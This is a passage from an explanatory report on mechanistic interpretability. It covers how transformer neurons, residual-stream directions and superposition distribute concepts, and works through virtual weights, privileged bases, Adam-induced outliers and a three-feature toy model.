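# How transformers spread high-level behaviour across groups of neurons, and what this means for locating concepts

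## What does it mean for a concept to be spread across neurons?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers that change with each new text, using billions of weights that stay fixed after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the changing numbers represent and how the weights turn one list into the next. Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the binary, the changing numbers are the memory, and the researcher has to figure out which parts of memory hold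 which variable.

A common summary of language models is that single neurons capture simple or partial features, while groups of neurons acting together carry high-level behaviour, meaning what a model does over a whole class of inputs, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. If that is right, nobody can find "French text" or "Texas" in a model by picking out one neuron, or remove it by switching one off. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal case in which each neuron in an image classifier would fire only for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red, but language models mostly don't look like that.

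The idea that a concept can be spread across neurons is much older than transformers, and it combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Separating them requires specifying exactly which numbers count as neurons.

### One token through one block

When a transformer processes the text "The capital of Texas is", it looks up the last token, "is", in a table and gets a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the list has 768 numbers. It is the start of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds something. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in these terms, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the architecture on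 the same description.

The model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds to the stream twice.

Attention comes first in the block. Each attention head computes weights for the current position and every earlier one; the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. Only attention moves information between positions, so the model needs it to bring information about "Texas" to the position where it has to predict "Austin".

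The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; Ferrando and colleagues call it the feedforward network) comes second, and it works on each position separately. Write $x$ for the residual stream at this position once attention has added its share. Leaving out a rescaling step and some constants,

$$h = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{out}\,h.$$

$W_{in}$ has one row per neuron. Multiplying row $i$ by $x$ gives a single number, which measures how well the stream matches the pattern in that row. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each of these numbers by itself. The simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. What comes out is the list $h$, and **the entries of $h$ are the neurons**. $W_{out}$ has one column per neuron, so the output is a weighted sum of columns:

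$$\text{output} = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_m w_m.$$

Each neuron $i$ has a fixed input pattern that activates it and a fixed vector $w_i$ that it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. For example, let $x = (1, 2)$ and let three neurons have the input rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their dot products with $x$ are 1, 2 and −1. After ReLU, the activations are 1, 2 and 0, so the layer adds $w_1 + 2w_2$ to the stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 blocks.

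After the last block, a matrix converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A neuron can therefore affect the prediction directly, through the vector it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing the input to later layers.

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly, to mean any single dimension of any component's output. This includes each of the 768 outputs of a whole block in BERT (an earlier Google model) and each of the 64 outputs of one of its attention heads. The difference matters because $\sigma$ acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which gives features some reason to line up with single entries there (a property called a "privileged basis"). A result about neurons in the broad sense may therefore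 not hold for neurons in the narrow sense.

### Features, concepts and directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents as a unit. A *concept* is a property that a person can name and wants to find. Sajjad and colleagues give the examples of words ending in "ed", gerund verbs and names of cities. Features and concepts may not match, since a network can have a feature that nobody has a word for, and a person may look for a concept that the network doesn't represent as a unit.

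Olah acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define. One definition, a meaningful and articulable property that the network encodes, excludes features that humans don't understand. Another, any function of the input, is too broad, because it makes a "car and cat" detector as good a feature as a car detector. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation decomposes into, but also suggests that they are whatever the network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. Nobody can check this last definition directly on a trained model, but it allows for features that have no neuron of their own.

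Researchers usually describe a feature that has no neuron of its own as a *direction*, a weighted combination of the activations in a layer, such as $0.6\,h_3 + 0.8\,h_7$. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero, so a layer can have a direction for plural without having a neuron for it. One direction is not always enough. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) points to small trained networks that arrange their inputs in circles or lattices, and a circle needs at least two directions.

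A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as legal citations and cake recipes. *Ablation* means setting a neuron to zero or another value, running the model again and seeing what changes. If the model starts writing "the keys is", the neuron was contributing to agreement between subject and verb. If nothing changes, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may be compensating for its loss, and ablating it alone can't distinguish these cases.

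### One unit per concept, or many

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element takes part in representing many entities. (They write "units", meaning the elements of any simulated network. Their units are not transformer neurons.)

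That definition covers quite different situations. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes them using colored shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colors and four shapes give sixteen possible objects.

A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object, which looks wasteful but is very flexible. With the right weights, a later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

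A code built from independent parts uses eight neurons, one for each of four colors and one for each of four shapes, so a red square activates two neurons. Whatever the network learns about red then applies to every red thing. But when a red circle and a blue square appear together, four neurons are active and the code doesn't specify which color belongs to which shape. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem.

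A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible settings. In this code, unrelated objects share neurons, no neuron means much by itself, and a later neuron generally can't pick out "red" with a weighted sum. In milder mixtures, "green" is neurons A and B together and "square" is D and E together, while each of those neurons also serves other colors or shapes. The neurons are polysemantic, but the directions A+B and D+E are still readable. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly.

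So a concept can be distributed whether or not individual neurons are interpretable. Olah's 2022 note illustrates this with word embeddings, which may contain separate directions for singular–plural and male–female. Such an embedding is already distributed, since different aspects of a word lie in different directions, but one could rotate the axes so that each aspect had its own coordinate. A made-up example shows how much the choice of axes matters. The last two columns hold the same information as the two before them, with the axes turned by 45 degrees.

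| Word | Plural | Female | Mixed coordinate 1 | Mixed coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.4 |
| queen | −1 | +1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| kings | +1 | −1 | +1.4 | 0 |
| queens | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1.4 |

The layout is simple along the right axes, but anyone who looked only at mixed coordinate 1 would probably give up on interpreting it, because it is high for "kings", low for "queen" and inactive otherwise.

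Hinton and colleagues also show how vague units can add up to something precise. In their model of reading, each middle unit comes on for any word in some set, and sends input to every element of meaning that belongs to any word in that set. An element of meaning becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The chance that a wrong element slips through is

$$f = \bigl(1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\bigr)^{u},$$

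where $p$ is the share of words whose meaning contains the element, $w$ the number of words in each set and $u$ the number of active middle units. With $p = 0.01$ and $w = 10$, a single unit leaves a chance of almost 9%. Ten units bring it down to about two in a hundred billion. Each unit says little about the word, and the overlap identifies it.

Researchers trained a small network with 20 middle units to map 20 words to randomly chosen meanings. There were enough units for each word to have its own, but the network learned to use many units for each word. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas with one unit per word it would have wiped out one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the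 meaning of another word.

### The claim in three parts

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) is probably the closest early statement of the modern claim. Smolensky rejects the hypothesis that individual units mean roughly what words mean, and proposes that concepts are "complex patterns of activity over many units", with each unit taking part in many such patterns. The example is a model of English past tenses, in which "go" is a large pattern over very fine-grained sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". This was a hypothesis about human intuition, and the model's builders chose those features by hand, so it is not evidence about what a transformer learns.

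Applied to transformers, the claim comes to three statements:

1. Partial features: a single neuron responds to something simple, or to a fragment of a concept.
2. Groups: high-level behaviour depends on many neurons jointly, so that no one of them is enough to produce or destroy it.
3. Correlation: the neurons in such a group tend to be active on the same inputs.

Partial features, groups and correlation need different tests. To test for partial features, researchers record a neuron over a lot of text and check which property predicts its activity. A neuron active only on French would be a counterexample. To test for groups, they ablate neurons one at a time and then together. Testing for correlation requires only the recordings and some statistics.

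The neurons that a behaviour needs, those that are correlated and those that detect a concept are not always the same. If a model had one neuron for plural and one for female, it would need both to write "queens", but the two might be close to uncorrelated across ordinary text. Two near-copies of the same neuron would be highly correlated even though either would be enough alone. Ablating a neuron that detects French perfectly might not harm the model's performance. Sajjad and colleagues mention "highly correlated group neurons", alongside "focused" neurons that learn a single concept. But Smolensky's hypothesis doesn't imply correlation. If anything, units that take part in many patterns, with different partners in each, should be only loosely correlated with each other.

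### Finding a concept and removing it

The first difficulty in locating a concept is deciding what counts as finding it. Olah (2023) points out that in the local code for colored shapes, a simple classifier trained on the sixteen neurons would easily detect "red" by adding up the activations of the neurons for red circle, red square and so on. But the classifier would be building the red feature itself, because the network has none.

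Testing every possible group of neurons is impractical. One layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. Sajjad and colleagues note that the general problem of ablating every combination is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate the search.

Removing a concept depends even more on the code. In a local code, ablating one unit deletes only one concept. In the king-and-queen table with mixed coordinates, setting coordinate 1 to zero to remove gender would erase both gender *and* number for "kings" and "queen", and leave "king" and "queens" unchanged. Subtracting the female direction, which uses both coordinates, would remove gender without affecting number.

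When a distributed code is damaged, retraining the network on some items can also restore others. Hinton and colleagues added noise to all the connections of their network's middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few of the words left out. Errors on the omitted words also fell substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Every weight helps to encode every word, so repairing the weights for some words repairs them for the others. Adding random noise to a tiny network is very different from deliberately deleting a concept from a language model, but this mechanism is a reason to test a removed concept again after any further training.

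## What does the mathematical framework for transformer circuits say about neurons?

How easily a person can find or remove a concept depends on the axes they look along, as the king-and-queen table showed. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out which axes a transformer's architecture gives a special role and which it leaves arbitrary. Their paper is mostly about attention heads. It covers neurons only in some algebra about the residual stream, an appendix on MLP layers and a few remarks on how hard the neurons were to interpret.

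### Virtual weights

Because layers only ever add to the residual stream, its value at one position after $L$ blocks is a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's embedding. In block $l$, the attention heads add the vector $a_l$ and the MLP layer adds the vector $m_l$. A vector added in block 2 is still part of the sum at block 40 unless a layer in between has added its negative.

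This makes it possible to calculate how strongly one neuron drives another, even with many layers between them. Suppose that neuron $i$ in an early layer has activation $h_i$ and adds $h_i w_i$ to the stream. Neuron $j$ in a later layer multiplies the whole stream by its input row $r_j$. Multiplying a sum is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results, so the part of $j$'s input that comes straight from $i$ is

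$$(r_j \cdot w_i)\,h_i.$$

The number $r_j \cdot w_i$ works like a connection weight between the two neurons, although the model doesn't store it. Elhage and colleagues call it a *virtual weight*. For a whole pair of layers, the virtual weights form the matrix $W_{in}^{(2)} W_{out}^{(1)}$, the later layer's input weights times the earlier layer's output weights. If $w_i = (2, 1)$ and $r_j = (1, -1)$, the virtual weight is 1, and an activation of 3 in neuron $i$ raises the input of neuron $j$ by 3. A neuron with the input row $(1, -2)$ would have a virtual weight of 0 and get nothing directly from $i$, though $i$ could still affect it through the layers in between.

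### Rotating the stream

The same algebra shows that the stream's own coordinates are arbitrary. Take any rotation matrix $R$, which has the property that $R^\top R = I$. Multiply every token embedding by $R$, and do the same to every matrix whose output goes into the stream, so that $W_{out}$ becomes $R\,W_{out}$. Then multiply every matrix that takes its input from the stream by $R^\top$ on the right, so that $W_{in}$ becomes $W_{in} R^\top$. Wherever the stream used to be $x$, it is now $Rx$, and an MLP layer computes

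$$\sigma(W_{in} R^\top R\, x) = \sigma(W_{in}\,x) = h.$$

Every neuron has the same activation as before. For instance, $x = (1, 2)$ and the input row $(1, -1)$ have a dot product of −1. A quarter turn changes them to $(-2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose dot product is still −1. The attention weights and the final scores don't change either, nor do the virtual weights, because $R^\top$ and $R$ cancel there too. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives the same procedure for current transformers.

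The original and rotated models behave identically, so their behaviour cannot establish that coordinate 300 of the stream, rather than some mixture of coordinates, represents "plural". Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

Inside the MLP layer, a rotation of the neurons doesn't cancel out the way a rotation of the stream does, because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately and so gives different results before and after a rotation. For example, if two neurons have the inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$, and rotating by 45 degrees then gives roughly $(0.7, 0.7)$. Rotating first gives roughly $(1.4, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

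Neurons can still be renumbered without changing what the layer computes, as long as the rows of $W_{in}$ and the columns of $W_{out}$ are reordered in the same way. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), the residual stream allows any rotation, whereas neurons with GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU, common in language models) allow only reordering. ReLU is slightly more permissive. A ReLU neuron could be split into two with the same input pattern, one contributing 30% of the original's output and the other 70%, and the layer would compute the same thing.

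A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues find a privileged basis only in MLP activations, tokens and attention weights. They think it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in the residual stream or in the vectors inside an attention head. This excludes much of what Sajjad and colleagues count as neurons.

The rescaling step before each layer is a complication because it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. One can fold the gains into the next matrix and then rotate freely, but this changes the form of the model. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which symmetries remain if the gains stay where they are. In models with RMSNorm, the kind of rescaling in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the only exact symmetries are then reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. A coordinate's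 number is still meaningless by itself, since coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of seven models in the ways that their rescaling steps permit, and the outputs changed by at most 0.00013. This relabelling does not change the activations of the MLP neurons.

### A hundred neurons per dimension

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers therefore contain 25 × 4 = 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the remaining 25 contain another 100. Everything the earlier neurons pass to the later ones has to fit through the stream. In the smallest GPT-2, the ratio at the midpoint is 24, with 18,432 neurons on each side of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a bottleneck and expect it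 to be unusually hard to interpret, which is a large part of why they work with virtual weights instead of studying it directly.

In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ vectors can all be at right angles to each other, so $100d$ neurons can't each write to the residual stream in a direction at right angles to all the others. A later neuron that picks up the output of one of them will usually pick up a little from many others as well, which is superposition in the stream. This doesn't imply that the neurons themselves are polysemantic, because a neuron that responds to exactly one thing would still have to share the stream with everything else.

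Competition for space may also lead some neurons to do something other than represent a concept. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input row and output vector point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron measures how much of a pattern is in the stream and adds the negative of that pattern, which would erase it and free the space. They call this "memory management" and offer it only as a hint, since the neurons might erase information only under certain conditions. If this interpretation is right, ablating such a neuron could do damage simply because old information stays in the stream and interferes.

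Crowding also makes virtual weights less trustworthy than the algebra implies. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer and a stream of only 256 dimensions. The researchers expected the neurons to be polysemantic, so they replaced them with features from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer through a few active learned features. They then multiplied out the weights connecting tokens, positions, features and output scores, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight only made predictions worse. It seems to exist because the vectors for so many tokens share 256 dimensions.

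Other large weights were useful, such as those connecting a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, so size alone doesn't separate the real connections from the accidental ones. A weight's effect on the output separates them better. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Even so, the model had more helpful virtual weights left than the original transformer had parameters, so a complete wiring diagram would be enormous even without the accidental connections.

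### What goes into a single neuron

In a model with one block, it is possible to write down everything that activates a neuron. Before the MLP layer, the stream at position $p$ holds the embedding $e_p$ of the current token, plus whatever the attention heads have brought in from the current and earlier positions. Head $k$ gives position $q$ the weight $A^k_{pq}$ and multiplies what it finds there by a fixed matrix $W^k_{OV}$. Ignoring the rescaling step and constants, neuron $i$ multiplies this sum by its input row, which gives its *pre-activation*, the number that $\sigma$ then acts on:

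$$z_i = r_i \cdot e_p \;+\; \sum_k \sum_{q \le p} A^k_{pq}\;\, r_i \cdot (W^k_{OV}\, e_q).$$

The term $r_i \cdot e_p$ is the current token's direct contribution to the neuron's input. The term $r_i \cdot (W^k_{OV}\,e_q)$ is the contribution the token at position $q$ would make through head $k$ if the head gave it all of its attention. Both terms have a fixed value for each token in the vocabulary, and only the attention weights $A^k_{pq}$ depend on the rest of the text.

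For "The capital of Texas is", with made-up numbers, the token "is" might itself add 0.2 to a neuron's input, $z_i$. If one head puts 70% of its attention on "Texas", which would add 3 at full weight, and the rest on "The", which adds nothing, then $z_i = 0.2 + 0.7 \times 3 = 2.3$. The neuron therefore activates at "is" mostly because of "Texas".

Elhage and colleagues compare a transformer neuron to a neuron in a convolutional image network, which has one set of weights for each relative position. The transformer neuron has one set for the current token and one for each attention head. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 12 heads, that comes to about 650,000 fixed weights per neuron. On the output side, multiplying $w_i$ by the matrix that produces the final scores gives the amount by which the neuron raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

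The formula is exact for the simplified model, but it doesn't show whether the neuron has a coherent meaning. The algebra would look the same even if the neuron had large numbers both for tokens common in legal citations and for tokens common in cake recipes. The formula is also harder to use in deeper models. By the second block, the stream contains the outputs of earlier neurons, which have passed through $\sigma$, so a later neuron's input is no longer just a sum of contributions from tokens. The formula must also include virtual weights from every earlier neuron, multiplied by activations that depend on the text.

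### What the 2021 paper leaves open

Elhage and colleagues analyse models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and therefore no neurons in the sense of this report. They call their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. (With a stream of $d$ dimensions, the four attention matrices have $4d^2$ weights between them and the two MLP matrices have $8d^2$.) Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that less than a third of the parameters can be understood without understanding neurons.

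*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* says neurons were expected to be fairly easy to interpret. They have a privileged basis, and they outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so there is more room. Information can also bypass an MLP layer through the stream, so the layer's neurons don't have to carry everything. In practice, the paper reports "limited success" in finding interpretable neurons. The exception was about 5% of the way through a model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

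That exception fits the idea that single neurons hold simple features, but it is a single remark, without counts or examples. The paper doesn't compare the complexity of single neurons with that of groups, and it includes no experiment that ablates neurons one at a time and then together, so it doesn't establish that neurons are low-level and groups are high-level. It does provide a reason to study MLP neurons rather than coordinates of the residual stream, and a way to calculate what those neurons connect to.

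The paper does include one good example of units that produce a behaviour together, and the units are attention heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and has now reached "Mr" again. A head in the first layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" carries a trace of "Mr". An *induction head* in the second layer gives a high weight to positions whose trace matches the current token, and raises the score of the token it finds there, "Dursley". This works even on random tokens, provided that the sequence repeats. Neither head could do it alone. (In 2023 Olah reported that a software bug had hidden some of the connections in the model, and that two of its induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.)

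### Are the stream's coordinates really arbitrary?

If the axes of the stream are arbitrary, a large feature should be spread across all of them instead of concentrated on a few. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate should typically be about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of the feature's length. But Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, a few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other.

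Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced this in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values somewhere in a test batch of about 130,000 tokens. They also measured kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which equals 3 for a normal distribution. If the axes were arbitrary, each coordinate would be a sum of many random contributions, and the kurtosis across coordinates should be about 3. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

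Something therefore makes the coordinates special. One possible cause is the rescaling step, which treats coordinates individually, but models whose rescaling step doesn't do this had tails at least as heavy. Another is rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers in the same coordinate. As a test of this explanation, every matrix of a trained model was rotated. The loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by much less than the difference between two training runs.

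They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but they nearly vanished when each layer had its own. Whatever causes the outliers seems to act on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and to depend on many layers sharing those coordinates.

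That left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights during training, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed only provisionally. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient (the gradient gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest), so the direction of its step depends on the choice of axes. For example, if the gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, so it lies along $(1, 1)$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the gradient about $(0.64, 0.78)$. Adam again takes equal steps in both coordinates, but in the original axes the combined step lies along $(1, 0)$. Plain gradient descent would move along $(1, 0.1)$ with either set of axes.

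Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the problem to Adam's squaring of the gradient coordinate by coordinate, which gives a different result after a rotation. Singh tested the effect in attention heads, whose internal vectors have the same rotational freedom as the stream. Two copies of a transformer initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each head. They remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention weights differed by 56% relative to their size.

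Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this more directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer Language Model Residual Stream*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent plus momentum it stayed around 0, although that run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Adam's role looks close to settled for small models. Whether Adam is the only cause in large models is harder to check, because training them without it would be so expensive.

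The rotation argument still holds, because it is about which functions a model *can* compute, and Adam only affects which of many equivalent versions training finds. But "no privileged basis" is too strong a description of real models, since a few coordinates of the stream are special in practice. It's less clear that these coordinates represent anything in particular, because a coordinate can have large values without corresponding to a concept. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some learned features line up with the outliers, but don't present it.

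### Two models, two sets of directions

Another way to test the basis argument is to train a model twice from different random starting points (*seeds*) and compare the results. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, the two models should have unrelated axes, while their neurons should differ mainly in order.

Theus and colleagues aligned two small GPT-2-style models, each with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They averaged the models' weights in various proportions and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the originals. Without alignment, it rose by 4.35. Reordering the neurons, the heads and the stream's coordinates reduced the rise to 1.58. When they kept the neuron and head reordering but fully rotated the stream instead of reordering its coordinates, the rise was 0.41. The rotation was close to arbitrary, with angles spread around the whole circle,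 which is roughly what the 2021 algebra predicts. The results suggest that neurons in one model have rough counterparts in the other, though a low loss after averaging doesn't prove that matched neurons respond to the same things.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compared the directions of concepts themselves in models with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, trained on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. Oskin aligned two of the models by their read-outs, the directions in the final stream that raise each token's score, and these matched well ($R^2 = 0.81$). The models' frames, Oskin's term for the sets of directions that hold intermediate concepts, were 89.7° apart on average. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are expected to be about 90° apart, so the angle has to be judged against comparisons. Random frames were 91.4° apart, while repeating the measurement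 within a single model gave about 20°. This test suggests that the two models make similar predictions but hold their intermediate concepts in unrelated directions.

This result goes further than the rotation argument and is hard to reconcile with the averaging experiment. The exact symmetry rotates the whole stream, including the read-outs, so if two models differed only by such a rotation, aligning their read-outs would have aligned their concepts too. Oskin's models must differ in some additional way, whereas one global rotation and some reordering removed most of the barrier between the smaller models in the averaging experiment. The difference could come from scale, from the training data, or from Theus and colleagues tuning their rotation to lower the averaged model's loss. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same pair of models.

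Concept directions also shift from layer to layer within each of Oskin's models, turning by about 29° at each step. They mostly turn together, so the angles between them stay roughly the same. The direction for French at layer 3 would therefore be a poor guide to its direction at layer 6, unless one also knows the rotation.

Oskin then tried to choose the frame in advance by giving each model a random set of axes before training and penalising correlations between the stream's coordinates along those axes. The models also had a fixed rotation halfway through and a second penalty that kept early layers away from the read-out directions. Seven of eight runs succeeded. Correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along the chosen axes than along others, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. Oskin takes this as a sign that developers could choose axes that are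 easier to interpret. That goal is still distant, because uncorrelated coordinates don't have to correspond to single concepts. The models were also all the same small size, and only five of nine ordinary training runs produced a usable model for comparison.

The relationship between two models matters a great deal when looking in one for a concept found in the other. Sweeney found that fine-tuning mostly leaves the stream's coordinates in place, with 96.2 to 100% retained across descendants of the same Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek base models. Between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no reordering of the whole stream held up on new text, and only 0.5 to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable counterpart.

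## Why would a network spread one concept over many neurons?

Many neurons write to the residual stream, which has few dimensions, so they share those dimensions. Properties of text may also share neurons, because there are far more properties worth tracking than neurons in a layer, and most of those properties are absent most of the time. In their 2022 toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would almost always be inactive.

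According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks avoid this waste by giving features overlapping directions, so that each neuron serves many features and each feature uses many neurons. This depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

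### Almost perpendicular directions

A layer can't have more exactly perpendicular directions than dimensions, but if the angles only have to be close to 90°, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The drawback is *interference*. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along another feature's direction gives about 0.036 instead of 0. One such error is harmless, but with 30 active features and errors of random sign, the total is typically about $\sqrt{30/768}$, or 0.2. If all 30 errors had the same sign, the total would be about 1.1, which is more than the reading from a feature that is active at strength 1.

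Theorems about capacity can seem to disagree because some cover the worst case and others the typical case. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, asked how many neurons a layer needs if fixed weighted sums are to read every feature accurately for every possible set of $k$ active features. The number grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input needs only about $k$ times a logarithm. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, kept the weighted sums but required only a high probability of success on a given set of active features. That also takes about $k \log n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of features. So with weighted sums, if twice as many features are active at once, the layer has to be about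 twice as wide to work on typical inputs and about four times as wide to work on all of them.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze $n$ features into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and the entry $W_i \cdot W_j$ of $W^\top W$ measures how much feature $j$ leaks into the output for feature $i$. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$.

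For very sparse data, inputs with a single active feature matter most. If that feature has strength 1, the loss, added up over the features, is

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the loss from representing features badly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. ReLU removes the loss from negative interference by turning negative readings into zero, the correct answer. A slightly negative $b$ also removes small positive interference, though it weakens the true readings too.

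Without the final ReLU, making features share dimensions never gives a lower error than dropping some of them. Suppose three equally important features have to fit into two dimensions. Dropping one gives an error of 1. If the features instead get directions of length 1, spaced 120° apart, each overlap is −1/2, and the six ordered pairs contribute 1/4 each, for a total error of 1.5. Shrinking the directions lowers this to 1 at best, the same as dropping a feature. With the ReLU, the length-1 directions give no error, because the ReLU sets the negative overlaps to zero.

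### Three features in two units

That arrangement is small enough to work through completely. Let $b = 0$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If only feature 1 is active, the hidden units hold $(1, 0)$. The readings are $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and ReLU turns them into $(1, 0, 0)$, which matches the original features exactly. The same goes for the other two features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that this works however strong the active feature is, so two numbers are enough for three features as long as only one is active at a time.

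If features 1 and 2 are both active, the hidden units hold about $(0.5, 0.87)$. The readings are $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$ and the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden units hold $(0, 0)$, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

Now delete a hidden unit by setting it to zero. The table gives the output when one feature is active at strength 1.

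| Active feature | Both units | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
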